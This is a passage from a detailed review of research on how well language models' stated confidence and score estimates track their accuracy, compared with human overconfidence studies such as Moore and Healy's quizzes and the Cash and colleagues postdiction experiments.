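The LifeEval data cannot be used to tell which of these possibilities is correct. The researchers analyzed one response per model to each question, and they ran every model except o3 at temperature 0, which makes the model pick the most probable token at each step. Their results therefore show how ratings vary between questions but provide almost no information about how a rating varies when the same question is repeated.

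The processes may also differ between models. Across LifeEval questions, the average correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 in the reasoning models and 0.48 in the chat models. The reasoning models' stated confidence retains most of the information about true probability, but its range is slightly compressed. A slope near 1, as in Claude Haiku 3, leaves almost nothing for a signal to explain, whether or not the signal is noisy. An account general enough to cover both groups would explain little about how either produces a number.

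### Whether the ratings concern the model's own knowledge

The correct confidence for a LifeEval answer can be calculated from population data. Once a model has guessed 78 for a man of 25, anyone with the life tables can calculate the chance that the guess is within five years of his age at death, without knowing anything about the model. A short program that looked up the tables would get a slope of 0 without monitoring anything. LifeEval therefore can't show whether a model has privileged access, and poor performance may only mean that the model is bad at estimating how widely ages at death are spread.

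Two respondents who give the same guess on LifeEval should also give the same confidence. On a trivia question, such as one about absinthe, two people who give the same answer can have good reason for different levels of confidence, because one may know more about the subject than the other.

The distinction is not entirely sharp for people. According to the theory of Gigerenzer and colleagues, a student who is 91% confident because of the soccer cue is also reporting a regularity in the world. The classic human tests may then measure knowledge of such regularities as much as self-monitoring. Still, to predict the student's confidence, an observer would need to know which cue she had used and, in some cases, whether she remembered the answer outright. An observer would need no comparable information about the respondent in LifeEval.

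Michael and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do better than chat models for much the same reason that people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. For some reasoning models, the explanation may instead be that they remembered figures from the life tables. Four models clearly used specific table figures in more than a third of their responses, and all four had slopes below 0.2. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a chat model, and without it the chat group's average slope would be 0.84. Recall does not explain the result for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that had a slope of 0.180 with almost no sign of recall.

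The researchers repeated the analysis on the 4,188 responses in which the judge found no evidence of exposure to the tables. The chat models' average slope barely changed, at 0.728, so their hard-easy effect does not depend on recall. The reasoning models' average rose slightly to 0.197, but that figure is much less reliable because DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had only 45, 35 and 36 responses left. The slope for o3 rose from 0.189 to 0.412.

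Michael and colleagues had planned to compare the models' written confidence ratings with token probabilities, a possible alternative measure of confidence. They obtained usable values from GPT-4o and the two Llama models. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, which was often slightly better calibrated. But the prompts for these questions had asked the models to reason in writing before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is a very likely continuation whether or not the reasoning was sound, so the token probability mostly measures how well the final letter agrees with the preceding text. The researchers moved the comparison to an appendix for this reason. The same problem affects any other study that asks for reasoning first and then reads confidence from the answer token.

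## Ten-question quizzes and comparisons with other people

In LifeEval, a model reports how confident it is in a statement about a population, and no human group has taken the test. A ten-question quiz comes closer to testing self-knowledge, because the respondent estimates how many questions it got right and how many somebody else did. Moore and Healy used such quizzes in their 2008 experiment. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. A general tendency to think well of oneself can't explain this pattern.

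### The human quizzes and the theory behind them

Eighty-two students took 18 quizzes, one easy, one medium and one hard on each of six topics, including science, movies and sports. Before each quiz, they assigned a probability to every possible score from 0 to 10, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They did this again after answering the questions but before learning their score. The mean of each distribution is the estimated score. Students earned up to $2 per distribution, under a rule that paid the most on average if they reported what they believed.

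To measure overplacement, Moore and Healy subtract the real difference between two people from the believed difference. With *x* for actual scores, hats for estimates, *i* for the student and *j* for the other participant,

$$\text{overplacement}=(\hat{x}_i-\hat{x}_j)-(x_i-x_j)$$

A student who thinks she beat someone by three points, and did, has not overplaced herself. The estimates made after answering gave these averages:

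| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −0.64.

Moore and Healy explain the reversal by what people know. A student has an imperfect sense of how she did and a poorer one of how others did. She therefore shrinks the estimate of her own score toward what she expected beforehand, and shrinks her estimate of other people's scores further. In the formal model, a score is the sum of the quiz's easiness and the student's own luck or skill. Let *m* be the score she expected and *y* her impression of how she did. Bayes's law then gives

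$$\hat{x}_{\text{self}}=m+\frac{v_S+v_L}{v_S+v_L+v_E}\,(y-m),\qquad \hat{x}_{\text{other}}=m+\frac{v_S}{v_S+v_L+v_E}\,(y-m)$$

where *v_S* is the variance in easiness between quizzes, *v_L* the variance in luck and skill between people, and *v_E* the variance of the error in her impression. The second weight is smaller because her own luck and skill are no guide to anyone else's.

Suppose the three variances are 9, 6 and 10. The weight is then 15/25 = 0.6 for herself and 9/25 = 0.36 for others. If she expected 5 and scored 2, and her impression was accurate, she estimates 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 3.2 for herself and 5 − 0.36 × 3 = 3.92 for someone else. She has overestimated her score by 1.2 points. If the others also averaged 2, she has underplaced herself by 0.72 points. If the scores were 8 instead of 2, she would estimate 6.8 for herself and 6.08 for someone else, so she would underestimate her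 score and overplace herself.

The students' estimates fit this account fairly well. Before the quizzes, they expected an average score of 5.36 for both themselves and the other participant, so they did not start out believing they were better. In a regression, a student's actual score had a weight of 0.86 in the estimate for herself and 0.31 in the estimate for the other participant. Her prior expectation had weights of 0.08 and 0.28, respectively. The theory doesn't explain overprecision, which was present throughout. Ranges that the students were about 90% sure of contained the actual score 73% of the time.

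This makes the quiz a more demanding test than a single confidence rating. A habit of writing high numbers could produce overestimation, but it would not by itself make overplacement change sign between easy and hard quizzes.

### Six ways of asking three models

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) adapted the quizzes for three models released in the first half of 2024: Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They could not obtain the original questions, so they took high-school and college questions in physics, chemistry and biology from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They took expert questions in the same subjects from GPQA, whose question writers hold or are pursuing PhDs. This gave them nine combinations of subject and level.

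They compared six ways of obtaining confidence. The last three columns give the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations.

| Method | What the researchers obtain | Llama 3 | Claude 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per question | An answer and a confidence rating | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Top-k | Several guesses, each with a probability | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
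| Sampling | Confidence combined over three sampled responses | 34.4 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| Token probability | The probability of the first token of the answer | 16.7 | not reported | not reported |
| Quiz | Ten answers and an estimate of how many are right | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| Answer-free | Only an estimate of how many it can answer | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

In the answer-free method, the researchers collect the ten answers in a separate prompt, so the model makes its estimate without having written any answers. This method has the lowest average error for all three models.

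These averages differ from the published ones because the article's column of averages swaps the figures for Claude 3 and GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues did not correct this in the conference version, so they credit GPT-4o with Claude 3's result, a 58.4% fall in error from the per-question method to the answer-free one. GPT-4o's error fell from 23.2 to 13.2, or 43%. That fall reflects two changes, because the answer-free method both leaves out the answers and replaces ten ratings with one count. Leaving out the answers cut GPT-4o's error by 26% compared with the quiz method, which uses the same kind of count.

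A low ECE is also weak evidence of self-assessment in this experiment. A respondent with Llama 3's accuracy who wrote "6" for every quiz would have an average error of 14.9, almost the same as the model's 14.5. Always writing "5" with Claude 3's accuracy, or "7" with GPT-4o's, would give 16.0. Nobody could pick those constants without knowing the results, and ECE can penalize varied estimates for chance variation when a subject has only about ten quizzes. Still, a respondent could achieve most of the improvement in the table without reading the questions, as long as its usual estimate was lower.

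The answer-free method's lower confidence estimates increased error on easy subjects. On college biology, where Llama 3 got 90% right, its error rose from 1.4 with the per-question method to 17.1 with the answer-free one. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 10 of the 17.1 points, so the model's estimates must have been too low on many of the quizzes. Claude 3's error on the same subject rose from 4.2 to 17.1.

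### Sensitivity to difficulty

Xu and colleagues report that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did, and they describe Llama 3 and Claude 3 as relying on a "standard" level of confidence. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model they also tested, shows this most clearly. With the quiz method, it estimated its score at 86% on high-school biology, where it got 74% right, and at 84% on GPQA biology, where it got 29% right.

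GPT-4o did better. When the slope analysis used for LifeEval is applied to its nine averages, confidence rises by 0.51 points for each point of accuracy with the quiz method and by 0.78 with the answer-free method. The same calculation on the three averages from Moore and Healy's students gives 0.87. Leaving out the answers therefore made GPT-4o's estimates more responsive to accuracy as well as lower, which could not happen if it always gave a constant number.

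The human figure is a rough benchmark at best. The students estimated their scores after answering, whereas the answer-free method collects estimates beforehand. Their hard quizzes were also much harder, and they averaged only 0.71 right out of ten. Guessing among four options would average 2.5, so those quizzes evidently weren't in the four-option format the models received. Someone who can't name a best-selling album knows that she has left a blank or made something up, but on a multiple-choice question she can always pick an option, and a quarter of blind guesses will be right.

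The lower sensitivity doesn't imply that a different mechanism produces confidence in models, although Xu and colleagues infer this. In Moore and Healy's theory, a respondent with a noisier impression of its performance should give that impression less weight, so the same mechanism can produce lower sensitivity.

The level of GPT-4o's estimates is better evidence of a difference. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy on all nine combinations, including those where it got about 95% right. If it were only shrinking an accurate impression toward a prior expectation, its fitted line would cross from overestimation to underestimation at that expectation. The lines cross at about 103% for the quiz method and 122% for the answer-free method, but an expected score can't exceed 100%, so something else must be raising the estimates. The students crossed over at about seven out of ten, and they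 underestimated themselves on easy quizzes. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, an earlier account of the same project, describes larger models as underestimating themselves on simpler tasks, as people do, but GPT-4o's published averages don't show this.

### Why leaving out the answers might help

Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model answers questions and makes its estimate together, producing the answers takes up most of its processing, so it gives a typical confidence level. They suggest that when the two tasks are separate, all of the processing can go to the estimate. They did not test this explanation, and they write that the mechanism remains unclear.

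Another possibility is that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated their confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. The four ratings should add up to 100%, but the totals ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when the prompt presented each option as the user's answer, and from roughly 198% to 315% when it presented each option as the model's own. The answer-free method includes no answer, so this bias could not raise the estimates. That would explain why the estimates are lower without any improvement in self-assessment, but not why GPT-4o's estimates also became more sensitive to difficulty.

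Whether the estimate is made before or after the quiz also changes what it is about. After the quiz, a respondent can review ten particular answers, but beforehand the respondent has only the questions, and an observer could also make an estimate based on how hard they look. Seo, Lim and Kim (2026), in *ADVICE*, instead make stated confidence depend on the answer. Stated confidence must depend on the answer to some degree if it is to help a user decide whether to trust that particular answer.

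Two further checks by Xu and colleagues show how much the estimate depends on the setting. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options, GPT-4o got 36% right. It overestimated its score with the quiz method (78%) and underestimated it with the answer-free method (25%). (The article gives an ECE of 6 points for the answer-free result, which is inconsistent with the other two figures, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, here 11 points.) In the other check, the researchers first shuffled the questions, which made little difference. They then cut the quizzes from ten questions to five, and GPT-4o's average overestimate with the answer-free method rose from about 12 points to about 16, even though its accuracy hardly changed.

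### Experts, laymen and randomly chosen people

Xu and colleagues studied overplacement by comparing each model's estimate for itself with its estimates for an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person. All three models gave experts higher estimates and laymen lower ones. Llama 3 and GPT-4o also gave the random person much lower estimates, while Claude 3 was more balanced. Accuracy stayed about the same whichever role the prompt named. The researchers conclude that the models' judgments about others are disconnected from actual performance.

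The conclusion depends on whose performance counts as "actual". According to the article, the models adopted each role, answered the questions and estimated their confidence. In the printed prompts, however, only the request for answers gives the model a role, by stating that it is a layman. The request for confidence describes a third person, A, who is a layman, and has the model estimate how many questions A can answer. The estimate is therefore about somebody else, but it is checked against the model's score when playing a layman, and no real layman took the quiz.

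This distorts the result. Write *C* for estimates and *A* for accuracy. The article's overplacement score is

$$(C_{\text{other}}-A_{\text{other}})-(C_{\text{self}}-A_{\text{self}})$$

Playing a role hardly changes accuracy, so the two *A* terms nearly cancel and the score is roughly the difference between the model's two estimates. Suppose a model gets 6 of 10 right, estimates 7 for itself and 3 for a layman, and still gets 6 when told to answer as a layman. Its score is (3 − 6) − (7 − 6) = −4, which looks like a serious misjudgment. But if real laymen average 3 on this quiz, the model's estimate for them was exactly right. Moore and Healy's formula then gives (7 − 3) − (6 − 3) = +1, a slight overplacement that comes entirely from the model's overestimate of itself.

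The example also shows that the two formulas have opposite signs. Xu and colleagues use "overplacement" toward experts to mean that a model rated experts above itself, which Moore and Healy would call underplacement. A reader who compares the labels across the two studies will get the direction wrong.

A lower estimate for laymen may thus be an accurate belief about people. But if the model made its estimate in character, as the article's main text implies, the estimate may not express a belief at all, just as an actor playing a nervous student can say "I'll probably fail" without believing anything about his own ability in physics. A researcher could test this by having the model answer ten questions as a layman, ending the role, and then asking how many of those ten answers are right. If the estimate returns to its usual level, the model gave the low number only as part of the role, but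 if it stays low, the role has affected how the model assesses its own answers.

In the article's demographic experiment, the models played a role throughout. The prompt told the model that it was, for example, a Hispanic woman in a certain age group, and then asked how many questions "you" can answer. Llama 3 and Claude 3 underestimated their scores in every role. Their estimates were lower as women than as men, and lower in the youngest and oldest age groups. GPT-4o's estimates barely varied. The article is inconsistent about race, describing the Asian persona as more confident than others in one place and as especially underconfident in another. Accuracy changed little in any role, so the differences in estimates most likely reflect stereotypes in the training text.

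The demographic results also raise doubt about estimates made without an assigned role, because developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, which is also a character. If a sentence about age or gender can change a model's estimate without changing its accuracy, its default estimate may partly reflect how a helpful assistant is supposed to sound.

### What a valid placement question needs

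Moore and Healy's students compared themselves with a real person who had taken the same quiz. A placement question for a model likewise needs a defined group of other test-takers whose scores the researcher knows. For example, the researcher could tell the model that 200 first-year chemistry students took these ten questions and ask it to estimate the score of one chosen at random. The researcher would separately ask the model to estimate its own score, without assigning it a role, and compare both estimates with the recorded results.

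Difficulty has to vary as well, because the theory predicts that placement errors reverse between easy and hard quizzes. The students based their estimates for others partly on how they themselves had done. A model could instead draw on text about what chemistry students find difficult, and might therefore know more about other people's performance than about its own. That would reverse the central assumption of Moore and Healy's theory, so a similar pattern of errors would need another explanation. Comparing the model with other models raises another problem, because its training text contains little about models newer than itself.

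### A survey-guessing task for people and models

Don Moore has since designed studies that give people and models the same task. In 2026 he registered two of them on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect forecasts of results they have not yet released. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) concentrates on overprecision. Respondents report a belief distribution, and the measure is its mean absolute deviation, the probability-weighted average distance of the possible values from their mean. If someone gives a 50% chance to a score of 6 and 25% each to 5 and 7, the deviation is 0.5. If the true scores are spread evenly from 4 to 8, their deviation is 1.2, so the reported belief is too narrow.

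The second study, listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform as *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, separately measures all three forms of overconfidence (overestimation, overplacement and overprecision). People and models guess how others answered survey questions, in the style of the television game *Family Feud*, whose contestants try to name the most popular answers. They then estimate their own performance and that of others. The platform lists November 30, 2026, as the closing date for forecasts, and its description of the study includes no results.

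Unlike the comparison by Xu and colleagues, this design includes a human group that does the same task and makes the same estimates. It can therefore test the pattern claim directly, including whether overestimation and overplacement move in opposite directions in models. However, the task may not measure the same thing in both groups. A person guessing what other people said can draw on her own opinion because she resembles the people surveyed. A model doesn't resemble them in this way, but its training text may include published survey results or lists of answers from the game show.

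Overprecision about one's own score is harder to define for a model than for a person. A person takes the quiz once, and researchers compare beliefs with scores across many people. A model can take the same quiz a hundred times. A belief concentrated entirely on 7 is justified if the model scores 7 every time, but too narrow if random sampling makes its scores vary between 5 and 9. The researcher's sampling settings therefore affect how overprecise the model appears.

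## Revising score estimates after the task

A person who has just finished a quiz knows how the questions went, which she couldn't know beforehand. Comparing her prediction (an estimate of her score before the task) with her postdiction (an estimate after it) therefore looks like a direct test of whether she monitors her own performance. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) collected both estimates from people and chatbots. They concluded that people learn about their performance from doing a task, whereas most of the models do not and often give less accurate estimates afterward.

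### Five studies of people and chatbots

In the first two studies, respondents predicted future events and estimated their scores only after making their picks, so these studies can't show whether respondents revised their estimates. In Study 1, 502 people picked the winners of American football games over ten weeks. They got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard made picks once a week. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. In Study 2, 106 people predicted nine Academy Awards. On average, they got 3.65 right and estimated 4.29. Over 15 runs each, ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 5.20 right and estimated 5.83, while Gemini, Bard's successor, averaged 6.13 right and estimated the same.

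Studies 3 to 5 added a prediction. Respondents did a few practice questions and learned the correct answers. They then predicted how many of the main questions they would get right, answered those questions with a confidence rating for each, and estimated how many they had got right. They received no feedback during the main round. Models did all of this in a chat, where their earlier answers and ratings remained as text.

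- **Study 3** was a drawing game like Pictionary. The 164 human players had 15 seconds to guess what each of 20 amateur sketches showed. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash played 30 times each, with the sketches uploaded as images.
- **Study 4** had 22 trivia questions with two possible answers, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did).
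- **Study 5** had 30 questions about an unnamed American university, such as whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. The data were not online. Respondents answered in three rounds of ten and gave a postdiction after each round.

Studies 4 and 5 each had 110 human participants and 100 runs each of ChatGPT-4o, a Gemini Flash model, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. In the table, "error" is the average absolute difference between estimate and score.

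| Task and respondent | Score | Prediction | Postdiction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drawing game (20)** | | | | | |
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| ChatGPT | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| Gemini | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| **Trivia (22)** | | | | | |
| People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
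| Gemini | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
| Sonnet | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| Haiku | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| **University questions (30)** | | | | | |
| People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| Gemini | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| Sonnet | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| Haiku | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

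### Who adjusted

Bittel wrote in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, that "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations." Cash gave the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and afterward estimate about 16. The drawing game fits this description. People's average estimate moved slightly toward their score, while ChatGPT's moved almost three points away from its own. Gemini recognized fewer than one sketch in twenty and then raised its estimate from 10 to 14.

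The trivia study does not fit this pattern, because average error improved after the task for both Claude models but not for people. People's predictions were nearly right on average, but their postdictions fell to 9.69, below the 11 they could expect from flipping a coin. Haiku's error also improved on the university questions. Over the three studies, people's error fell reliably in the drawing game and marginally on the university questions. Models' error fell reliably in three of ten comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in one. Cash and colleagues note in the article that Haiku is an exception, but the announcement makes it sound as if the contrast between people and models has no exceptions.

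The direction of the revisions explains much of this pattern. People's average estimate fell after all three tasks, and Haiku's fell after both of its tasks, while those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet rose every time. Sonnet's rose by about one point in each study. This made it more accurate on trivia, where it had started two points too low, but pushed it above the actual score on the university questions, where it had started only a third of a point too low. People's estimates fell by 1.46 points on trivia, where their prediction had been about right, and by 1.24 on the university questions, where it had been too high. A respondent that always revises in the same direction will sometimes become more accurate without having noticed anything about its performance.

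People's confidence does not always fall after a task. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people completed planning tasks and could ask an AI system for advice. Their confidence in themselves rose after the task, especially among those who had declined the advice.

### Whether the revisions followed performance

If respondents learn from a task, those who did well should give higher postdictions than those who did badly. The averages in the table can't show whether this happened, but the article's standard deviations and t-tests contain enough information to calculate it. Let *Q* be the postdiction, *S* the score and *D* the difference *Q* − *S*, with *s* for standard deviations, *n* for the number of respondents and *t* for the result of the test comparing *Q* with *S*. Then

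$$s_D=\frac{|\bar D|\sqrt{n}}{|t|},\qquad r_{QS}=\frac{s_Q^2+s_S^2-s_D^2}{2\,s_Q\,s_S}$$

where *r* is the correlation between postdictions and scores. For people in the drawing game, the average difference is 0.49, *t* is 2.09 and *n* is 164, so the standard deviation of the differences is about 3.0. The standard deviations of postdictions and scores are 2.97 and 2.27, which gives a correlation of about 0.37. The same calculation for their predictions gives about 0.30. People who recognized more sketches thus gave somewhat higher estimates, and the relationship may have become slightly stronger once they had played.

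The correlation between people's postdictions and their scores was about −0.07 on the trivia questions and about −0.2 on the university questions. People's error on the university questions shrank because their estimates became lower and less spread out, not because the better performers knew that they had done better. The models' eight correlations in these two studies range from about −0.17 to +0.11, including those for Haiku, whose error fell both times. In the drawing game, 30 runs per model are too few to distinguish the correlations from zero.

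People in the two question-and-answer studies may have had little to notice about how well they did. Flipping a coin for 22 questions would get 11 right on average (standard deviation 2.35), and participants averaged 11.52 (2.17). On the 30 university questions, a coin would average 15 (2.74), and participants averaged 15.45 (2.49). Differences between participants were no larger than luck would produce, and nobody can sense whether a blind guess was lucky. In the drawing game, however, a player who has no idea what a sketch shows can tell that she is stuck. Moore and Healy's students also had more to notice because their quizzes ranged from very easy to nearly impossible, and the students' estimates followed their scores closely.

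The evidence that people gained insight from the task thus comes mainly from one of the three studies. The evidence that models lack such insight is also weak, because runs of a single model share the same knowledge and differ mostly through random sampling. A fair test of insight would have to vary how well the model does, for instance by making the main round much harder than the practice round in half of the chats. A model with insight would lower its postdiction only in those chats.

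### Confidence in single answers

Cash and colleagues also used AUROC (0.5 is chance) to test whether the confidence ratings for individual questions separated right answers from wrong ones. In each cell below, the first value is calculated from all of a group's answers together, and the second is the average of separate values for each person or run.

| | Drawing game | Trivia | University questions |
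|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.57 |
| ChatGPT | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| Gemini | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.57 |
| Sonnet | not tested | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.53 |
| Haiku | not tested | 0.48 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.53 |

Across all five studies and both methods of calculation, models did better than people in 10 of 28 comparisons, equally well in 14 and worse in 4. In the Academy Awards study, the pooled value was 0.75 for ChatGPT and 0.58 for people.

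Pooling may put people at a disadvantage. If one participant rates her guesses at 60% and another rates his at 90%, mixing their ratings hides any order within each person's answers. Runs of one model use the scale in much the same way, so pooling should affect them less. All four comparisons in which people did better used values calculated separately for each respondent, but these are noisy because each rests on only a few answers.

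Even with that allowance, it is hard to argue from the ratings that people were clearly better at sensing what they knew. Gemini's results in the drawing game also show that the two kinds of judgment can differ widely in accuracy. Its ratings distinguished its few correct guesses from the rest about as well as people's ratings did, but its estimate of the total was off by more than 13 sketches. The ratings result leaves out 11 of its 30 runs, which had no correct guesses.

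### Koriat's cues and the argument from experience

Cash and colleagues explain the difference between people and models with a theory that the psychologist Asher Koriat published in 1997. Koriat proposed that people have no direct view of the strength of their memories and must infer it from cues. Wei, Soderstrom and Meade (2025), in *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, review the theory and the experiments on it. The theory distinguishes three kinds of cue:

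- **Intrinsic cues** are features of the material, such as how closely two words in a pair are related. They can mislead. People expect to remember words in large print better, although print size hardly affects memory.
- **Extrinsic cues** are the conditions of learning, such as how long and how often someone studied the material.
- **Mnemonic cues** come from the person's own dealings with the material, such as how quickly an answer came to mind or how well she did on an earlier test.

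People interpret intrinsic and extrinsic cues using their beliefs about what makes things memorable, whereas mnemonic cues work through experience. With practice, people rely more on mnemonic cues, and their judgments tend to become more accurate.

Cash and colleagues argue that models almost certainly have access to intrinsic cues, because their training text shows which topics are hard, and almost certainly lack mnemonic cues, because those depend on feelings. Whether models can use extrinsic cues is less clear. Doing a task gives a person new mnemonic cues, so her postdiction should be more accurate than her prediction, while a model's should not. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a podcast from the Psychonomic Society, Oppenheimer cites the results as the reason to think models lack this sense of ease or difficulty. He adds that he isn't sure the team entirely agrees about what processes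 the models use.

The article's general discussion is more careful than the announcement. It warns that similar results need not come from similar processes, and suggests that people may use true metacognition while models "may be merely parroting" the confidence judgments in their training text. As evidence that the processes differ, it notes that people and models were overconfident on different trivia questions. In the drawing game, though, people's and ChatGPT's overconfidence correlated at 0.91 across words. Neither result is strong evidence about mechanism. A sketch that looks like the wrong thing will make any respondent overconfident, whatever process produces the ratings.

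Poor postdictions don't show that a respondent lacks mnemonic cues, because a respondent can have a cue and fail to use it. The inference also leads to the doubtful conclusion that Haiku has mnemonic cues and people in the trivia study lacked them, if a smaller error after the task indicates such cues. People's ratings for single trivia answers in that study were no better than chance, although Cash and colleagues hold that people use mnemonic cues to monitor this kind of uncertainty.

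Whether models lack mnemonic cues depends on what counts as one. If a cue must be a feeling, the experiment can't show whether models have any, since it measures only numbers. If a cue is information that arises while the model answers, there is evidence that models have some. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found a signal related to confidence at the line break just after an answer, before the model writes its rating. When they replaced this activity with activity from an answer that the model had rated low, the new rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. The signal also contained information about the rating that the answer's token probability did not. These experiments tested single answers, so they do not show that a model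 combines twenty such signals into an estimated score.

Later studies have also found that models assess themselves better after a task. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence was better calibrated and more predictive after answering than before in nearly all settings. The gains were modest overall and largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal that it is hard. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), all eight models tested as agents on step-by-step tasks judged their final result more accurately at the end than at the start, though they still overestimated it. Such an agent may be able to see the effects of its actions, whereas nothing in the trivia study revealed whether an answer was right. A general claim that models can't revise their self-assessments is therefore too strong.

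### A hundred chats with one model

Cash and colleagues analyze each chat as if it were a participant, and acknowledge that repeated chats with one model are unlikely to be independent in the way that different people are. This affects the effect sizes. Cohen's *d*, the usual measure, divides the average difference between estimate and score by the standard deviation of those differences:

$$d=\frac{\bar D}{s_D}$$

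The denominator of *d* reflects how much individuals differ in a study of people, but in a study of a model it reflects how much one system's output varies from chat to chat, which is much less. In the trivia study, people underestimated their scores by 1.83 questions on average and Sonnet by only 1.10, but Sonnet's effect size was almost twice as large (*d* = 0.78, compared with 0.41 for people). If a developer removed all randomness from a model's output, the denominator would fall to zero and *d* would be infinite, even though the model's mistake could stay the same.

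The error scores also mean different things in the two groups. Before the trivia round, people's average error was 3.51 questions and ChatGPT's was 3.39, which Cash and colleagues count as equal accuracy. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their predictions averaged only 0.37 below their scores. ChatGPT's predictions averaged 3.33 above its scores, so nearly all of its error was consistent overestimation. A user could correct for this by subtracting three from ChatGPT's estimate, but no single correction would help much with the human estimates.

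How many observations a hundred chats provide depends on the question. For a claim about how ChatGPT-4o answers these 22 questions, they are a reasonable sample. For a claim about language models, the relevant sample is the four models. Suppose a study has *k* models with *m* runs each, and a share *ρ* of the variation in postdictions lies between models. The effective number of independent observations is then

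$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The published figures for trivia postdictions give a *ρ* of about 0.70, so the 400 chats are equivalent to about 400 / (1 + 99 × 0.70) ≈ 6 independent observations. This estimate of *ρ* is rough because it comes from only four models, all free chatbots from three companies. Raising the temperature setting, which Cash and colleagues mention as a possible remedy, would make the chats vary more but would not make them separate individuals.

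### Where a postdiction could come from

When a model writes its postdiction, its "experience" of the task is the text in its context window and the internal activity it computes from that text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues point out that a model computes the same internal state at the end of an answer whether it has just produced the answer or received it in a prompt. Rereading the record therefore recreates the computation, provided the record is complete and includes any reasoning from the original chat. A person who reads a record of her quiz a week later does not get back the experience of taking it.

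At least three processes could turn that text into an estimate without the model reviewing how the task went. One is giving a **default number**. Gemini's postdictions averaged 72% of the maximum in the drawing game, 75% in the trivia study and 67% on the university questions, while its actual scores were 5%, 45% and 56%. ChatGPT's postdictions were 80%, 78% and 76%. People's varied more, from 44% to 64%. The comparison is rough because the model versions changed between studies, but a default of about 75% would produce most of the models' figures.

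A model might also estimate its score by adding up its earlier ratings. If it has rated 22 answers at 78% each, the sum is 17.2, which is what ChatGPT wrote on average. Such an estimate would inherit any overconfidence in the ratings and add no new information. People evidently didn't add up their ratings. The rating scale in the trivia study started at 50%, so a full set of ratings adds up to at least 11, but the average human postdiction was 9.69. Participants may have counted the answers they felt they knew and underestimated how many of their guesses were right. Gigerenzer and colleagues found a similar gap in 1991, when people estimated that they had got fewer answers right than their average confidence implied.

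The estimate could also be a **defense of earlier answers**. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stick to their earlier answers, using questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two options, then made a final choice after receiving advice, supposedly from another model. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". This comparison can't be made with people because they can't be made to forget what they have just said.

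Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contained no information, the model's confidence in its first choice was almost exactly right with the answer hidden (an average excess of 0.001) and far too high with the answer visible (0.210). The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. On a very easy task, the model changed the first answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, so simple copying does not explain the effect.

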